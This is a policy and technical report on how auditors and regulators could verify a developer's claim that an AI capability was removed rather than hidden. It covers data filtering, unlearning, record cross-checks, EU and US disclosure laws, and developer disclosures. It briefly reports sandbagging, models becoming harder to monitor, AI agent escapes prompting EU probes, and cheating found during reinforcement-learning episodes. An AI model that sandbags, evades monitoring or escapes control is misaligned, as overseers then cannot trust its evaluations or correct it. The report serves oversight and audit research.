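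Weng and colleagues used a training method that divides the data among many small models, so that deleting an example requires retraining only some of them. Earlier work had found this to be 2.45 to 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch. The main difficulty was memory, since a widely used version of SGX, Intel's system for running code in a protected enclave, gave programs only about 94 megabytes. The researchers kept most of the data and models outside the enclave and used the enclave to check that nobody had altered them. The weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up almost 150 times the enclave's memory, so the proof of concept gives little idea of what resources the method would need for a large language model. The method also does not protect against every attack on the enclave itself, so the verifier has to trust the chip's design.

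A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a developer prove that it had trained a model correctly without revealing the data or the weights. In principle, the verifier would not need to trust either the developer or the chip maker. However, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) reports that general-purpose methods take impractically long to produce such a proof, and it proposes a more specialised method. Choi and colleagues also considered cryptographic proofs too slow to use.

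Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A cryptographic proof has to account for all of them. If producing a proof took 1,000 times as long as training, proving a one-month run would take more than 80 years on the same equipment.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning and includes defences against two published forging methods. These proofs are more practical for unlearning than for pretraining because unlearning involves far fewer steps. Even a perfect proof would only show that the program ran correctly on the committed data. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could run a correct program on forged examples, so verification also requires rules about where the data came from.

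### Comparing the records with one another

Auditors can make lying difficult without proving every training step. If a filter record is true, several other things should also be true, and an auditor can check them:

- The amount of data that went into the filter, minus what it removed, should match the amount in the training log. Running the same filter on a sample of the raw data should remove the same documents.
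- The model's loss on texts about the removed subject should fall no faster than its general improvement would explain.
- The computing that the developer used should match the size of the model and the amount of training data.
- The model should not be able to recite long passages that appear only in removed documents, and it should relearn the subject about as slowly as a model that is new to it.

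Suppose a developer says it trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10²² operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run should take about 41,700 chip-hours. If the computing accounts show 45,000, about 3,300 chip-hours are missing from the training log, enough to train the model on another 80 billion tokens.

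There may be an innocent explanation, such as crashes or abandoned experiments, but the auditor knows what to ask about. The accounts won't help find small additions, however. Training the same model on another 100 million tokens would take about four chip-hours, and Shilov and colleagues' small model needed fewer tokens than that to relearn biology. A relearning test is more likely to reveal such an addition, if the addition taught the model much about the subject.

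A false record has to agree with all the other evidence. Suppose a developer trained a model on a dangerous subject, suppressed the capability, and now claims to have filtered the data from the start. The developer has to change the filter record, the document counts and the training log. The early checkpoints will also show that the model was learning the subject. If the developer replaces them with checkpoints from a model that was not trained on the subject, training from those will not lead to the released weights. The surest way to make the files consistent would be to train a model on filtered data, as the developer claims to have done.

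If a false record has an even chance of passing each of three independent checks, it will pass all three one time in eight. Passing all three would be enough to make the doubtful record in the earlier worked example as credible as the trusted one. Real checks are less independent, because the same employees may control the filter record, the training log and the checkpoints. This makes evidence from outside the team especially valuable, such as a cloud provider's bills, hashes that a third party received before training, or a relearning test that the auditor runs.

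Even so, auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be able to do so only at the highest of their four assurance levels, and they consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would allow many of these comparisons without publishing the data.

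Comparing records may catch honest mistakes more often than lies. An engineer may load an old version of a dataset, or a filter may crash and let a batch of files through. The filter record would then be wrong even though everyone involved believed it, and the document counts or checkpoint scores might be the only sign of the error.

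## What the law requires developers to record and disclose

An auditor can compare a filter record with a training log only if the developer kept both and has to hand them over. The European Union's AI Act and several American state laws require developers to document their models. Legislators designed these requirements to address copyright, privacy and catastrophic risk, and the main laws contain no rule for a developer that claims to have removed a capability. Some of the required entries would still help an auditor tell whether a model never learned a capability, lost it, or still has it but doesn't show it.

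### The technical file in the European Union

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large language models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the main duties. A developer must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and keep that documentation up to date. It must provide the documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, but the public has no right to see it.

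Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which developers must provide "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*). The list includes the type and origin of the training data, how it was curated (for example, by cleaning and filtering), the training techniques and the computing resources used. Developers of models with *systemic risk* must also describe their evaluations and any adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

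The three models from the start of this report all score 26 percent on the biology questions. The file on the first would mention a filter. The files on the other two could describe the same unlearning method without showing that it erased the capability in one model and hid it in the other. An authority could therefore probably identify the model that never learned the subject, if the developer gave enough detail. But the annex does not mention recall, thresholds or the stages at which a filter ran, so a developer could truthfully report a pretraining filter without mentioning midtraining.

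The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply that the Commission published in July 2025, puts the annex's requirements into a Model Documentation Form. The form has an entry for a general description of how the developer turned the data it acquired into training data, such as by cleaning, normalisation or augmentation, and another for methods of detecting unsuitable sources. Neither entry requires the developer to name a subject it removed or estimate how much of that material it missed.

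The form is more useful for detecting changes in a developer's account, because signatories agree to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. However, Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither company committed to using the form. Developers that do not adhere to the code have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

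Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents. Annex XII entitles them to information about the type and origin of the data and the curation methods, subject to trade secret protection. A company that makes laboratory software could learn from these documents that the developer filtered its data, but probably not how well the filter worked.

Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from producing both sets of documents if the models' weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the models pose systemic risk. The difference between an erased and a hidden capability matters most for open models, because anyone can fine-tune them and could restore a hidden capability. Outsiders can run a relearning test on an exempt model, but they cannot reconstruct the record of how its training data was filtered from the weights.

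### The public summary of training content

All developers of general-purpose models, including open-source developers, must publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. If they cannot find some of the information for those models, or if finding it would be a disproportionate burden, they must state and justify the gap.

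Developers have to use the AI Office's template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the template is meant to increase transparency about the content used for training. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) describes the required information as "high-level" and intended to help enforce copyright and data protection law.

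The template's three sections reflect that purpose. The first identifies the model and the developer, and the second lists the sources of the data. For web pages, a large developer names the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content it collected. The third describes how the developer processed the data, particularly how it respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content. Scientific papers about viruses are legal, so the entry on illegal content doesn't cover a filter like O'Brien and colleagues', though the developer could mention it voluntarily.

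The domain list is also a poor substitute for a filter record, because it might show that the developer collected pages from a virology journal but not which articles remained after filtering. The entry on synthetic data is more useful, because developers have to identify general-purpose models that generated text for training. This could reveal that a model trained on filtered web data had also learned from the output of a model whose training data was unfiltered.

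According to WilmerHale, a developer that continues to train a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. The firm also says that a company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it used for the modification. A reader needs both companies' summaries to find out what the modified model might have learned.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe a framework they developed with Mozilla's support for grading these summaries. Of the five published summaries they reviewed, only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus clearly met the Act's standard, and Apertus received top grades throughout. Blankvoort et al. found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

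Five summaries from developers willing to publish are weak evidence of the industry's average quality. The missing summaries are the more important finding, and an official's remarks that month support it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported the official as saying that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. For claims of removal, though, even a top grade means only that a developer completed a template that has no entry for hazardous subjects.

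### The model report

The Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model, the evaluations, the measures taken against systemic risks and the reasons for releasing it.

This report is much closer to what an auditor needs. The chapter lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, alongside fine-tuning a model to refuse some requests. Signatories have to explain how their measures work and what limits those measures have. They also commit to evaluating the model thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating it, including by guarding against sandbagging. To explain the limits of unlearning convincingly, a developer that relied on it would almost have to say whether the capability returned after fine-tuning.

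However, the chapter does not require a relearning test for every model or prescribe a comparison with a model never trained on the subject. The AI Office could therefore receive a long report that does not distinguish erased capabilities from hidden ones. The public sees at most a summary, from which the developer may omit sensitive details.

### What the Commission can demand

Before August 2026, the law required developers to produce these documents, but the Commission had no power to enforce that duty. It could get access to models only if the companies agreed. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers took effect on August 2, as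 Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documents that developers must draw up and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That wording is broad enough to cover filter code, samples of kept documents and checkpoint scores. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, and that purpose would be clearest if the developer had counted the removal among its measures against systemic risk. A request would be harder to justify for a smaller model whose developer had only advertised the removal.

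Article 53 requires developers to document the training process but does not mention keeping checkpoints. If a developer deleted the weights from before unlearning, the Commission could not obtain them by request and would have to rely on whatever scores someone recorded at the time.

The Commission can also evaluate the model itself for compliance or systemic risk, using independent experts if necessary, according to its *Article 92* page. Before a compliance evaluation, it must find that the information it obtained through requests is insufficient, according to the article's text as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the kinds of access in a draft of the detailed rules include source code, model weights and permission to inspect and modify. This access would allow a relearning test, which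 modifies the model by fine-tuning it. Combined with the power to request information, it could give the Commission both the training history and a relearning result.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because an article from August 26 already described the requests and Mätzler represents developers that deal with the AI Office.

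Euractiv based that article, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. One set of requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The other set covered copyright and went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

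In October, Virkkunen told TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported more than 30 companies across both subjects. Euractiv and Mondaq both give more than 30 for the copyright group alone, but that is probably the total for both groups.

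The Commission at first declined to name the recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She also said the Commission had sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. None of these accounts mentions a question about hazardous-data filters or unlearning, although answers to the questions about access for evaluators could include some of the same information.

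Later steps have focused on security incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

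### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

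A developer could satisfy these rules by reporting a low score on a biology test and adding a sentence that says it filtered its training data. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. That rule would cover the claim "we removed the model's ability to help with biological weapons." A developer that makes this claim falsely therefore takes a legal risk, but the law doesn't require developers to publish evidence that they removed the capability.

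SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but only those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that training had used an unfiltered dataset might not be protected.

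Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 2013 (2024), has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must state whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data and, if so, why. It must also say when the developer first used the datasets and whether it used synthetic data. Because the law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, the summary must cover fine-tuning data as well.

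Of the public documents, this comes closest to recording a hazard filter. A developer that filtered out material on biological threats would have processed its data for a safety purpose, and the dates might show that one dataset was added late. However, "we filtered the data for quality and safety" could be enough to answer the question about cleaning, and that statement would be true whether the filter caught nearly every target document or missed half of them.

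xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, compel it to speak and leave it unsure what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but said xAI had not alleged that its datasets or cleaning methods were unique. A developer with an unusual filter for hazardous subjects might have a stronger trade-secret claim.

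California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both laws of 2026, concern AI auditing and certification. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 as a proposal for AI auditors to enrol with the state. Approval and enrolment could make auditors more credible, but neither by itself gives them a record of data filtering to examine.

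New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, which would have been valuable for relearning tests. Later amendments brought the law close to SB 53, which has no equivalent requirement.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028. An auditor who is allowed to examine the data and checkpoints and fine-tune the model could tell the three states apart. An audit of whether the company follows its own published safety policy might not distinguish them.

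At the federal level, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. They committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. To assess whether a capability was removed, an external auditor would need the same access as an auditor in Illinois would.

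### How far each document helps

The table lists separately whether each document helps show that the model never learned the subject and whether it helps distinguish an erased capability from a hidden one.

| Document or power | Who sees the result | Did the model ever learn the subject? | Is the capability erased or hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical file, including the Model Documentation Form | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Partly: covers filtering, but not error rates | Rarely: describes the method, perhaps without a relearning test |
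| AI Act information for customers | Companies that build on the model | Slightly: outlines the curation methods | No |
| AI Act training summary | Public | Slightly: lists data sources and teacher models | No |
| Model report under the Code of Practice | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Partly: covers filtering used as a safety measure | Partly, if the developer reports a relearning test |
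| Reply to an Article 91 request | Commission | Yes, if it includes reliable filter records and checkpoint scores | Only if the developer has relearning results |
| Article 92 evaluation | Commission and its experts | Only with the training history as well | Yes, with permission to fine-tune and a suitable baseline |
| SB 53 framework and model summaries | Public | No, beyond the developer's own claim | No, unless the developer volunteers test results |
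| SB 53 summaries on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| AB 2013 dataset summary | Public | Slightly: mentions cleaning, its purpose and dates | No |
| RAISE Act documents | Public and New York authorities | As for SB 53 | As for SB 53 |
| Audit under Illinois SB 315 or the White House accord | Auditor | Depends on access to data and checkpoints | Depends on permission to fine-tune |

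The public receives the documents that are least useful for checking whether a capability was removed. This is partly deliberate, since a regulator can read a keyword list or a description of a company's data without passing it to competitors or attackers. But customers and independent researchers who doubt a claim of removal must then rely on the regulator to ask about it.

### Penalties for false or incomplete documents

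In the EU, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

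Accounts differ on when a company can be fined for not answering a request for information. Mondaq writes that the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request. Euractiv writes that the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one, this time under threat of a fine. According to Mätzler, the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". That fits Euractiv's account, because Mondaq describes a similar arrangement for some AI systems, in which companies may ignore a simple request but risk a fine for giving a false answer.

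Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would have to use its general law against unfair business practices, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. Breaking the White House accord carries no legal penalty.

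How much a penalty deters also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion falsifies a filter record and has a 5 percent chance of being caught. The maximum fine multiplied by that chance is €30 million in the EU. Under SB 53 it is $50,000 for a single violation, though prosecutors might count several. That $50,000 is far less than the cost of retraining a large model on properly filtered data. Damage to the company's reputation could matter more than either sum.

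The laws also treat honest mistakes differently. Suppose a filter crashed and let a batch of files through, and the developer then publicly claimed that its model was never trained on the subject. SB 53 would excuse the statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. In the EU, the Commission could still impose a fine if it judged the error negligent. A developer that had compared its document counts and sampled the kept data would be in a better position under either rule.

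### Whether the duties should be stronger

Uuk summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing use and evaluation results. The EU should also be able to verify claims that a capability was removed, since a regulator that receives only a low score and a description of the method cannot independently check either.

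Developers' main objection is that detailed records contain trade secrets. The mixture of data in midtraining is commercially valuable, and a filter's thresholds could help a rival copy the filter. This is a strong reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to withhold the records from the AI Office, which must treat documents obtained under Article 53 as confidential and receives them through a protected platform that the European Commission provides. Confidentiality rules do not prevent every leak, so inspecting the most sensitive files at the developer's premises would be safer.

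The objection about compelled speech is specific to the United States. American courts usually allow the state to require companies that sell products to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. The number of documents a filter removed would probably qualify. Saying whether those documents were dangerous takes more judgement, and a company could argue that the state was making it take a position. The objection would be weaker against a duty to give records to a regulator in confidence than against a duty to publish them.

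Blankvoort and colleagues respond to the complaint that training summaries are burdensome by noting that small research teams have already published good ones. Their point holds for summaries but only partly for evidence of removal. A large developer could easily afford the 1,000 hours of reading in the earlier sampling example, which would cost €50,000 at €50 an hour. Training a second large model without the subject, to provide a baseline for relearning, could cost almost as much as training the first. A law could reasonably require the sampling and let developers choose a cheaper baseline.

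Publishing the records could also help an attacker. A list of keywords and removed papers would reveal which material the developer considered most dangerous, and an account of what the filter misses would reveal what the model may still know. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed documents and labelling criteria even though they were publishing research. SB 53's redaction rule suggests a workable compromise, in which the developer tells the public that a detail is missing and why, and keeps the original for an authority to examine.

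A badly designed documentation duty might discourage developers from removing capabilities. No law described here requires developers to filter hazardous subjects out of their data, so if only those that filtered had to produce expensive records, a developer could save money by not filtering. Legislators could avoid this by basing the duty on how a developer uses the claim that a capability is missing. A developer that cited the missing capability as a reason to release a model with fewer safeguards would have to show its filter record, checkpoint scores and relearning results. One that filtered its data as an extra precaution and kept its other safeguards would have to show much less.

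## What developers disclose by choice, and what they withhold

None of the laws described so far requires a developer to publish the error rate of a hazard filter or the result of a relearning test. The public therefore learns about removed capabilities mostly from what developers choose to disclose, and the large developers disclose very little.

### The reduction in Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. "Differentially" presumably means Anthropic wanted to lower the model's hacking skill more than its ordinary programming skill. A week earlier, the company had said it would limit the release of a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. Opus 4.7 was the first of these weaker models.

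Anthropic's announcement gives no method, data or before-and-after scores for the reduction. The Natural 20 newsletter issue *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* calls the mechanism "not technically detailed".

The claim is also narrow. It would be true if Anthropic had filtered hacking material out of the pretraining data, left security exercises out of post-training, or applied an unlearning method near the end of training. It would also be true if Anthropic had only tried one of these on a test version and then dropped it. Filtering could have left the model without some of the skill, while a late unlearning step could merely have hidden it.

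The Opus 4.7 system card includes scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz compares these scores with those of two other models.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, partial exploits | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |
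| Firefox 147, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, so flat cyber scores are roughly what one would expect if its cyber capabilities had been mildly reduced. But a model that already scores 96 percent on Cybench has little room to improve, and partial exploits in Firefox nearly doubled.

Comparing Opus 4.7 with its predecessor also mixes the effect of the reduction with that of every other change Anthropic made. The one-point fall on CyberGym could reflect a six-point gain from general improvement and a seven-point loss from the reduction, or just chance with no reduction at all. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction would isolate its effect. If Anthropic used a late unlearning step, it would already have had such a version in the checkpoint from just before that step.

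Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, is "somewhat more capable" than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. The company also says it avoided deliberate cyber training for Opus 4.8, but it is unclear whether this is the same approach it tried with Opus 4.7.

In Anthropic's defence, it did not use the reduction to justify weaker protection for Opus 4.7. It added classifiers that block high-risk cyber requests and set up a programme through which security professionals can apply for access. Its vague sentence about the experiment would be a much more serious problem if the safety of the release depended on it.

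### Anthropic's paragraph on training data

Anthropic's single paragraph on the training data for Claude Opus 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Anthropic used almost the same sentence for Opus 4.7 in an earlier version of its Transparency Hub, and used it again on the hub in October 2026 for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Those three descriptions differ mainly on the use of customers' data. The opening phrase, "a proprietary mix of publicly available information", goes back at least to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.

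"Classification" could refer to a filter for weapons-related text, like the one Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic in 2025, or equally to a filter for spam or badly written pages. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's products use the filter from that study. The study reported raw scores and each classifier's performance, which shows that Anthropic can publish such figures without publishing dangerous documents.

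The Opus 5 system card also has a "Training data review" section, which covers the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, not the contents of the pretraining data. Anthropic used automated tools to summarise roughly 1.5 million training episodes from the final phase and look for cheating or unexpected actions. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. The same tools could probably count how many of the 1.5 million episodes involved a security task. That count would help test Anthropic's statement that it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks.

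### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models it released in August 2025. In the model card, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says the company reused a filter from GPT-4o but doesn't report how well it worked. The 2024 system card for GPT-4o mentions OpenAI's moderation tool and safety classifiers but doesn't give recall, precision or the number of documents removed. Any error rates OpenAI measured for GPT-4o might not apply to gpt-oss, because gpt-oss was trained on text with a focus on science, mathematics and programming, which may contain more borderline biology than a general model's data.

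OpenAI also tried to estimate how dangerous someone could make the models after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. METR reviewed the methodology and published a summary in October 2025.

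The tests provide little evidence about the filter. OpenAI did not publish results for an unfiltered gpt-oss, so the fine-tuned models could have fallen short of o3 because of the filter, because they were weaker in general, or because the fine-tuning could have been better. The biology version could search the web during the tests, so its scores reflect what it looked up as well as what was in its weights. OpenAI also cannot recall the weights if somebody later finds a better way to fine-tune them.

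### The disclosures compared

Other large developers describe their training data in terms similar to Anthropic's. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists "safety filtering" alongside deduplication and quality filtering. xAI's 2025 card for Grok 4 mentions deduplication and classification for quality and safety. Neither company names a hazardous subject in these passages.

The fully open projects OLMo and Apertus publish their code and checkpoints, and let outsiders inspect or rebuild the training data. The Apertus developers filtered out toxic text, personal information and material whose owners had objected to its use. They were not aiming to remove a dangerous capability and do not claim to have done so, but anyone can search the data to see how much virology it contains.

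The table compares these disclosures, with O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* models as an example of what a research team has managed to publish.

| Model | Subject removed or reduced | Method | Error rates | Stages | Before-and-after results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cyber capabilities | Undisclosed | None | "During its training" | None, only scores for other models |
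| Claude Opus 5 and the 5.5 models | None named | Deduplication and classification | None | Undisclosed | None |
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | GPT-4o's filters | None | Pretraining | No unfiltered version, but results of worst-case fine-tuning |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None named | "Safety filtering" | None | Undisclosed | None |
| Grok 4 | None named | Deduplication and classification | None | Before training | None |
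| OLMo and Apertus | No dangerous capability | Public code | Outsiders can measure them | Outsiders can check | Public checkpoints |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Biology covered by WMDP | Keywords and a classifier, with public code | Partial | Pretraining and midtraining | Yes, with unfiltered models and relearning tests |

Cost may explain why the commercial developers publish no results for an unfiltered comparison model, but not why they publish no error rates.

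*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2024 edition had also found that companies were persistently secretive about access to data and its copyright status.

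Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition uses revised criteria and adds companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the averages are not directly comparable. The index also gives points for disclosure in general, so a company could gain points for describing its data sources and still publish nothing about a hazard filter.

### Why developers withhold the details

Before publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare the draft alignment section with internal discussions. In the prompt, Anthropic gave some of its reasons for withholding information. It did not want to disclose "competitively sensitive information", draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not substantiate. These reasons concerned the alignment section, but all three could apply to a record of a removed capability.

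Competition is the most obvious reason developers withhold information. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic regards details of its training and computing as trade secrets. But a rival would learn much less from a biology filter's recall or two benchmark scores than from the midtraining mixture, so a developer could publish those figures and keep the mixture secret. Brundage and colleagues write that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under controlled terms.

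Copyright gives developers another reason to withhold their sources, though they are less likely to say so publicly. A list of sources could help an author or publisher sue, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. An auditor checking a hazard filter needs to read documents but does not need to publish their titles. This only partly protects the developer, because a court might order the auditor to hand over its notes. The auditor could reduce this risk by inspecting the files at the company and taking away only counts and error rates.

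Publishing the list of removed documents could show attackers what to add back by fine-tuning. This risk is greatest for open-weight models, because users of a closed model may not be able to fine-tune it on such material at all. A developer can keep the list secret, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and still publish the filter's error rates, which would help an attacker very little.

A company that cannot substantiate a claim could publish the result with its uncertainty instead. Readers would have learned more about Opus 4.7 from a sentence such as "We tried to reduce cyber skill, and the score fell by three points, give or take two" than from the one Anthropic published.

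Even a trustworthy auditor could leak confidential information. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small group inside METR may see. Limiting access also reduces the damage a dishonest employee could do.

Redacted reports have also worked in practice. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from its models, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted internal review, and interviewed key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and to answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see. A review of a filter record could work the same way.

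An AI model could also read confidential files and publish only its conclusions, as Mythos 5's check of the Opus 5 draft suggests. Mythos 5 found the draft section honest but identified two main shortfalls, and Anthropic revised the draft. Mythos 5 also flagged inconsistent references to model snapshots, an error that could invalidate a claim about unlearning. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly.

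Anthropic supplied the reviewer, the prompt and the files, which limits the review's independence. After a similar review of Opus 4.7, the researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted by Mowshowitz, proposed making the summary unreasonable to various degrees to see whether the reviewer objects. An auditor could do the same with a filter record by adding a false statement, such as a claim that the filter covered midtraining. If the reviewer missed it, its approval of the real record would be weak evidence that the record is accurate.

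### What auditors would see at each level

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which specify how much an auditor should see before making a claim of a given strength. The last column of the table applies these levels to removed capabilities.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees of the training | Use for checking a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Company statements about training; query access to several checkpoints | Compare scores before and after unlearning, if the company supplies both checkpoints |
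| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; subsets of the training data; records of how the company allocated its computing | Estimate what the filter missed in the sampled data, and repeat some internal tests |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin; full access to weights | Run the filter and a relearning test, and look for undisclosed training |
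| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips | Rule out a falsified record |

An AAL-1 audit cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and a hidden capability probably does. An auditor at this level could reasonably conclude that the capability did not appear in ordinary tests, which the developer's own low score had already indicated.

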